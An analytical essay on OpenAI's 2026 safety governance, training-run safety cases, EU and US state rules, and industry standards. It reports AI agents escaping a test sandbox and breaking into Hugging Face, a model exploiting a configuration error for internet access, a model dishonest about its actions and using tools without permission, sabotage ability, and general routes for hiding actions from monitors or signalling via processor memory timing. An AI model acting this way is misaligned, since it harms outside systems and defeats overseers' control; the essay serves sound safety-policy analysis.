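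The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards it requires for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cyber. OpenAI requires these safeguards because such a model might break out of the systems that contain it or sabotage research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group considered the release a breach of California law as well, which now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

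OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including SAG, agreed. OpenAI had given the same interpretation in the system card on release day.

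The wording gives each side some support. In the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the safeguards requirement in the next column doesn't include that condition. The Midas Project read the requirement as written, while OpenAI read it in light of the risk it was meant to address. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the passage didn't look ambiguous to him.

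The framework's section on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in *any* of the three areas. OpenAI lists this as a "potential response", so it may not be binding, but it is hard to reconcile with the narrower reading. OpenAI had warning of the problem in July 2025, when *ChatGPT Agent* called the trigger for misalignment safeguards ambiguous and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy.

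If long-range autonomy is the condition, the decision depends on whether the model has it, and OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

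The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate a complete cyber operation against a reasonably hardened target. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including social engineering where necessary. A model could have the first ability without the second, for example if it couldn't deceive people, but failing to rule out the first is a reason to doubt that the model lacks the second. OpenAI treated doubt about cyber capability as a reason to apply safeguards, but a lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason not to require them.

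A misalignment report could have made this reasoning explicit without requiring any new safeguard. One of the five claims OpenAI permits is that the model can't carry out the harm on its own, and under the framework, the evidence for this should come from tests of long-range autonomy. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore have tried to meet the requirement by arguing that the model lacked this ability, but it would have had to explain why its proxy tests were good enough. OpenAI instead decided that the requirement didn't apply, so it didn't have to make that argument.

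The other claims would also have been difficult to support. OpenAI had been monitoring internal Codex use for five months, and took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to be misaligned. But the monitoring reviewed actions only after they happened, and OpenAI said this wasn't adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Apollo Research found that the model rarely acted deceptively. It also found that the model could sabotage AI research tasks better than human experts when told to, and warned that such gains may weaken arguments based on inability. Apollo's tasks were short and didn't test whether the model could hide sabotage from real supervisors.

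OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex posed little danger inside the company. The dispute couldn't settle that, because OpenAI had named a safeguard but published no detailed argument for omitting it. Outsiders could only debate the wording of a table, while OpenAI could explain the requirement's purpose after it had classified the model. If OpenAI had stated in advance what level of autonomy would trigger the safeguards and how it would measure it, critics could have challenged the evidence instead.

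The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the requirement in a future version of the framework, and in August it said it was rewriting it.

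## OpenAI's 2026 plan for safety cases before training runs

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about a model that employees already used in their daily work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm at an earlier stage, during a test. A safety case written just before release would come too late to prevent such harm, and by the end of September OpenAI was proposing to write one before training.

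### Why the Critical threshold applies before release

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is dangerous once novices can use it, so keeping it inside the company removes most of the risk. Keeping a Critical cyber model inside the company is much less reassuring, because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems could cause the harm itself if given a task, some tools and internet access.

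Training can provide all of these. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. To train an agent this way, a company has to let it run code and use tools. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) also points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training. Staff therefore let the model act before they know how it will behave.

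The July breach of Hugging Face followed this pattern. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, a group of OpenAI's agents was trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity exam. The agents used a previously unknown bug to escape the test environment, then got into Hugging Face's systems.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

On 7 August, OpenAI judged that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's new monitoring. Classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators.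 OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and released the model that month. Later in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026).

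At the end of the month, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't part of the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the same base model.

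The cancelled model also shows why a safety case for training is hard to write. Staff can test a finished model before release, but a safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, using evidence from its predecessors and from *checkpoints*, the versions saved partway through training. GPT-6.1 Astra turned out less well aligned than the model before it, so good alignment results for one version are weak evidence about the next. OpenAI says in its November post on managing risk that it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research and depends heavily on security and *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, so a safety case built this way would mainly be a control argument.

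### Required documents and an ideal

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star".

The requirement therefore covers only the documentation, and the safety case remains a goal. A team could comply with a well-organised file that describes a run's safeguards but doesn't argue that they are sufficient. OpenAI's explanation is that unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

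David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before leaving the company, thinks the comparison with those industries should make developers more rigorous. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his argument that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear industry, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than a single meltdown. OpenAI may be right that a rigorous case isn't feasible yet. It would then have to choose between starting the training run with a weaker argument and waiting, and because its plan is only an aspiration, it isn't committed to either.

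The trigger is an improvement because OpenAI would require the documentation for any frontier RL run, without anyone first having to decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold. That decision caused difficulties for Anthropic with its entry-level researcher threshold and for OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex. Miotti and Wasil's proposal to use computing power as a trigger has the same advantage.

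The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. Read literally, they also wouldn't require a safety case for a separate test like the July exam, although OpenAI does want tamper-proof records of what agents do in tests.

### The technical safeguards

OpenAI divides the technical safeguards into alignment, containment and monitoring. The left-hand column of the table below lists some of its measures, and the other columns sketch how a safety case could use them.

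| OpenAI's measure | Claim it could support | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents and staff search training tasks for loopholes, and staff adjust the graders | Training doesn't reward cheating | A more capable model finds loopholes that they missed |
| Staff track whether models recognise tests | Test results predict behaviour outside tests | A model recognises tests without showing it |
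| Automated graders never see a model's reasoning | The reasoning stays informative enough to monitor | Another part of training teaches the model to hide its intentions |
| Red teams attack the sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs | The model can't get out | A later checkpoint is better at escaping, or the attacking model holds back |
| A live monitor looks for misaligned actions | Staff learn of an attempt in time | The model misbehaves in a way the monitor wasn't built to detect |

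The rule about graders protects monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor would lose one of its best sources of evidence.

OpenAI wants the live monitor to have high *recall*, meaning it catches a large share of misaligned actions. Suppose a run produces a million agent transcripts a day, and in ten of them the model tries to break out (invented figures). A monitor with 99% recall would miss about one attempt every ten days. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, or one every minute and a half. They could handle that many only by relying on automated investigators, which may also make mistakes. A safety case would therefore need to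 give both the recall and the false-alarm rate, and show that the review process can cope with both.

### Who can stop a run

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is safer than relying on someone to be awake and willing to stop an expensive run. But an engineer could acknowledge an alert promptly and then misjudge it.

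The time limit also has to be short compared with the time the harm takes. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. Knight Capital's faulty software, which the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case cited, did its damage in 45 minutes. The pause must also work, and Robinson mentions a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

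OpenAI also wants people to challenge the case before a run begins. The fullest account of this process is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone other than the case's writers looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to the research lead or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

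The dissent report is the part of the plan that most resembles a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted safety case writers to search for defeaters and record them, and OpenAI would give that job to someone with less reason to defend the original argument. A recorded objection also gives an approver something specific to answer for if the run goes wrong.

The vetoes formally give the three approvers more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But two of the three are responsible for research, and all three work for the company. Mowshowitz, who has long favoured many veto points, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. The vetoes also matter only if the chief executive can't overrule them, as he can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

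Dissent also depends on people being willing to write it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said that the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whatever the reason, a junior employee who has to write a dissent against the chief scientist's project may now be more cautious.

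OpenAI would also hold senior leaders accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, would get enough access to check the case. If someone discovered a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff would start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

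### What happens after an incident

If a model seriously misbehaves, OpenAI wants researchers to find out how training produced the behaviour. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model many times from the same point to count how often it misbehaves. Staff could ask for the original transcripts. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings and planned improvements when the investigation ends.

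Staff should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model has influenced, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. A company may use one model to write training data for another or grade that model's answers. Stopping the first model doesn't remove what the second has already learned from it. A safety case for the second model might also cite the first model's grades as evidence.

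Mowshowitz would most like OpenAI to count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would make the evidence much better. If a model tries to escape 500 times and the sandbox holds every time, counting only successful escapes would hide the company's complete reliance on the sandbox. Leaders whose performance reviews depend on incidents also have a reason to prefer a narrow definition.

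### An argument or a longer list?

Austin Long, a doctoral student who works with safety assurance researchers at the University of York, describes a useful standard for comparison in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Safety assurance begins at the start of development and continues until the system goes out of use. Designers decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, assess how likely and how severe the risks are, reduce them, and support an argument with evidence. They usually consider harm from intended use and leave deliberate attacks aside, but in a training run the attacker may be the model itself.

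OpenAI's timing fits this description, and its measures would supply much of the evidence. But the guidelines lack the reasoning that connects the measures to a conclusion about risk. A team could list a sandbox and a monitor without considering whether a model could use the same method to escape the sandbox and hide from the monitor.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

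Residual risk is the other weak point. Mowshowitz lists "residual risk completeness" among the guidelines and comments only that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern". He seems concerned that a developer will list the ways a run could go wrong, deal with each one and treat the list as complete. Clymer and colleagues had a similar difficulty with red teams that miss routes to misuse. The problem is worse here because a model that is better at hacking than its supervisors may find routes they would not think to list.

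Even a complete list wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI doesn't appear to have set a limit, but Mowshowitz discusses two possible ones. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, thinks OpenAI treats its RL training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan wants OpenAI to train only when it can guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay for, and OpenAI did pay. He considers potentially unlimited damage a different matter. Either rule would give the approvers a reason to reject a case. Heelan's would probably stop much more training, since no company can prove that a sandbox has no flaws.

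For now, the guidelines are a longer list of safeguards with a promising review procedure. The dissent report and the vetoes could turn the list into an argument if the approvers had to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried out the plan, but that it still wouldn't have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also says that nobody yet knows how to write one.

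### The evidence for resuming training

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, and announced the resumption on 23 October. It now trains frontier models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise browsing, and limits on which agents may communicate with each other.

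Cutting the connection is a substantial safeguard because, as long as the barrier holds, it protects outsiders whatever the model tries to do, while a monitor has to recognise bad behaviour. To test the barrier, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. They found ways to escape the *virtual machines*, software that imitates a separate computer and isolates an agent from the real one. Agents also passed messages by changing data in a processor's temporary memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws it found in the virtual machines, and it added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

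The messages show why enumeration is risky. Someone listing the ways agents can communicate would think of networks and shared files long before the speed of a processor's memory. The red team also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on affected systems. A safety case that covered only the sandbox could miss a flaw in ordinary software that handles incoming data.

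Finding and fixing these flaws made training safer, but it doesn't establish how many remain. Two teams could estimate that by searching separately and comparing their results. If each finds ten flaws and five are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20, so the teams have missed about five. If only one flaw is the same, the estimate is 100, and they have missed about 81. The method tends to underestimate the total because both teams find the easy flaws, but an approver would still learn more from it than from a list of repairs. Using AI agents as the red team adds another doubt, because a misaligned agent could find a good escape route and not report it.

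OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every vulnerability from their review that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI also plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it didn't say what those improvements would be.

The public evidence for resuming was therefore mostly about containment. In August, OpenAI had said it also wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. Under its September proposal, structured documentation should have supported the restart. OpenAI may have written this documentation internally, but it doesn't appear to have published a safety case, a dissent report or the approvers' reasons for letting training continue.

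### Safety cases in use by November

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It described a safety review before a model moves between each of three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. This fills part of the gap left by the September guidelines, which covered only RL training. But OpenAI also wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so that group's review is optional, at least as worded.

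Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that at the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a completed safety case for any training run by then, but some documents exist. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Transluce, will see "safety case documentation" while it examines OpenAI's alignment tests.

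Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for each evaluator. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

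Apollo Research has the assignment closest to reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough to be refuted. For example, one confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

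Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could therefore find that a model tried to subvert its safeguards but not learn whether anyone had written a dissent about that training run, or whether the three approvers had read it.

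## Laws and shared standards that ask for a justification

OpenAI chose to write safety cases for its training runs and is free to stop. An external rule is harder to abandon, but how much it adds depends on what the company has to produce. Some rules require only a framework that describes how the company manages risk, or a list of safeguards. Others require the company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Union's rules come closest to requiring a safety case.

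### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of their most capable general-purpose models, which are risks of large-scale harm to the public. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

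Under that chapter, a company writes one framework for all its models and a Model Report for each model. The framework has to cover at least four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable *risk tiers* based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can choose another acceptance criterion.

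The tiers work much like capability thresholds, but the company must also explain and justify how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found little reasoning of this kind in companies' own policies.

The company also has to leave a *safety margin* in case the model improves after testing, the tests fail to draw out its full ability, or attackers get around the safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, modest errors in three inputs were enough to use up a margin that looked wide. A company that relied on such a calculation would have to explain why its margin was wide enough.

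The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it has to take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then assess the risks again.

The Model Report must give the company's reasons for proceeding:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
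- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company made the decision, and whether anyone outside the company contributed to it

The conditions are defeaters that the company writes down in advance, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case wanted its writers to do. For the invented company with a model past the biological threshold, one condition might be that a universal jailbreak circulates publicly for more than a week, which staff could check every day. "A significant change in the threat landscape" would also be a condition, but staff could argue indefinitely about whether it had happened.

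If a company has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, it must reassess the risks and update the report. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if, for instance, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

A good Model Report would have most of the parts of a safety case. But the Code doesn't require a company to divide its argument into claims and link each one to evidence, so the company could submit a persuasive essay whose weak steps are hard to find. The company also sets its own level of acceptable risk.

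### What the Commission sees and what it can do

The European Commission's AI Office receives the Model Report essentially unredacted, normally by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it first sends an interim report, which must include its reasons for proceeding. The company publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive details.

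The company doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. In this respect the Code is weaker than the licensing rules for nuclear plants.

The Commission can act afterwards, and has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

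A reviewer outside the company can therefore reject the argument, though possibly only after millions of people have started using the model. The Code also sets no common risk limit for the Commission to apply. If a company accepts a 1 in 20,000 chance of a catastrophic attack, the Commission would have to show that this criterion was inappropriate or that the company had failed to justify it.

### Three American state laws

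California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds and safeguards. The framework must also describe how they review whether the safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively internally. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

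The developer therefore needs a procedure for judging adequacy, but it doesn't have to publish an argument that its safeguards are adequate, and nobody outside the company has to check one. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to write vague ones, since "we will take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than "we will ban accounts within an hour." In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI, the two sides disagreed over what one row of a table required, and the law gave them no reason to discuss whether the model was safe enough.

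SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that publishes a justification therefore takes on some legal risk that it could avoid by publishing only a list of safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a developer would have needed an argument that the risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended law adds a state office to oversee developers, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

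There is less evidence about Illinois's SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as a transparency bill. If that description is complete, a developer in Illinois has to disclose how it addresses risk but doesn't have to show that its measures are sufficient.

Anthropic backed all three bills. According to The Decoder, Amodei argued later in 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk.

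California may also get more people able to review safety arguments. In September 2026, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for two bills then on their way to the governor (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would require developers to write safety cases, but a later law that did would need such reviewers.

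### How OpenAI answers both sets of rules

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it wrote for Europe under the Code. The full European framework may therefore contain details that aren't public.

| What the Code requires | OpenAI's public answer | What remains unclear |
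| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control | Manipulation has no tiers, and most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" |
| A way to decide whether risk is acceptable | Staff weigh the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards | How much remaining risk is acceptable at each tier |
| A safety margin | OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold if it can't rule this out | How much margin it leaves for safeguards that fail |
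| A justification, and the conditions under which it would lapse | Staff document both, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The conditions for any particular model |

OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do before safeguards are added, so they don't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model in Tier 2 for biological capability stays in that tier whether its safeguards stop 95% of attackers or 50%. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with residual risk above "acceptable levels", but outsiders can't tell from the framework in which of these cases it would release the model.

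The margin has the same weakness. Treating a model as dangerous when the tests are inconclusive, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, is a sensible precaution, but it allows only for errors in measuring the model's capability. Under the Code, the margin must also allow for attackers getting round the safeguards.

In this document, OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That bar is far lower than the one for severe harm in the company's Preparedness Framework, yet Tier 2 for biology is almost the same as the older High threshold. A model just below Tier 2 might still help someone kill 60 people. OpenAI would need to explain why a threshold it set for much larger disasters is also right for smaller ones.

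OpenAI also says that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The Code normally requires a signatory to have independent evaluators test the model, although it can skip this if, for example, the model is similar to one already known to be safe. Those evaluators supply evidence about the model, but they don't have to judge whether the company's justification follows from that evidence.

OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the newer document, for practices that go beyond current law. This separation could limit what SB 53 enforces. The Midas Project dispute centres on a requirement for misalignment safeguards when a model with High cyber capability is used internally at large scale. That requirement is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the newer document. If OpenAI ignored it today, a prosecutor might first have to prove that the law covered it.

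Anthropic has also written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that the company has one submission for the law and another "for real". Two documents can make sense, since laws use their own definitions and a company may want to promise more than the law requires. But the public then has to work out which promises a regulator can enforce.

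### A standards body without a regulator

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight.

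ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes the body's main job as setting practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. It would also help developers test models before release, and the companies were considering whether it should assess models itself.

Benchmarks of this kind could supply the acceptance criterion that the companies' own policies lack. If each company had to show that a skilled red team needs at least 500 hours (an invented figure) to find a universal jailbreak, outsiders could tell when one failed. But a benchmark could also be a checklist of measures, such as running a classifier and having a bug bounty. The reports don't say which kind the companies have in mind.

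The new body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the AI companies had first wanted federal oversight. The comparison with FINRA is weak without that oversight, because a government agency supervises FINRA, most brokers that deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

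Some companies may never join a shared standard. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. This matters because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all allow themselves to take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. A shared standard would stop members from using one another's safeguards as an excuse, but they could still cite those of a company outside the group.

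Lehane presents industry standards as a complement to mandatory federal rules. He also wants the law to require developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". That would require developers to justify their safeguards, at least for misalignment, though he doesn't say who would judge the demonstration.

### A proposal for proof at every threshold

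On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this idea to the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for shared standards. First, standards should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds.

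The second principle is close to Pistillo's 2025 proposal, except that the thresholds would apply to every developer. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They cite OpenAI's pause in September, which they say hurt the company competitively.

To set the thresholds, they would use *perplexity* alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that wasn't in its training data and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a passage of N tokens, in which the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ at step i,

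log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

Pachocki thinks new abilities emerge as this score falls, although nobody can predict which ones. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

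Perplexity has a practical advantage as a trigger because staff can track the score during *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They could stop at an agreed limit before anyone had used the model for a dangerous task. But in a safety case, the developer has to specify which harms its safeguards prevent. It can do this when approaching a biological threshold, but when approaching a score of 0.70 it would have to defend its safeguards against abilities that nobody has identified.

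The measure also misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology during that period, so a standard that relied on perplexity alone might have missed the change that led OpenAI to add its biological safeguards. This is a strong reason to keep the other evaluations, even though it remains difficult to decide from them whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

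Scores are also hard to compare between companies because models divide text into tokens differently and companies test them on different data. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code, according to Infocom, a Greek news site that summarises a TechCrunch report on the proposal. An industry standard would need a common test set that every developer kept out of its training data.

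### The first test and what is left open

For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on *monitorability*, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki suggests a shared limit that developers wouldn't cross until they reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to red-team the safety cases for such models by the time anyone first uses them.

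This is a sensible place to start, because a control argument fails if staff can't see what the model is doing. A developer might show that its monitor catches 99% of planned sabotage attempts, even when the model has learned that someone is reading its reasoning. But monitorability is only one part of the case, because a developer could understand its model perfectly and still have weights that are easy to steal or classifiers that a novice can get past.

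Altman and Brockman don't specify how much monitorability is enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. According to Infocom, the post also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. For now, a developer trying to follow the second principle wouldn't know when it had to make its argument, what the argument had to show, or who would judge it.

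In legislative proposals published the same day, Amodei was clearer about who should decide. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could block models that exceeded the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

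Amodei didn't propose values for the thresholds either. Unlike OpenAI's post, his plan includes an outside reviewer, but the summaries don't make clear whether a company would have to prove its safeguards are adequate or the agency would have to prove they aren't.

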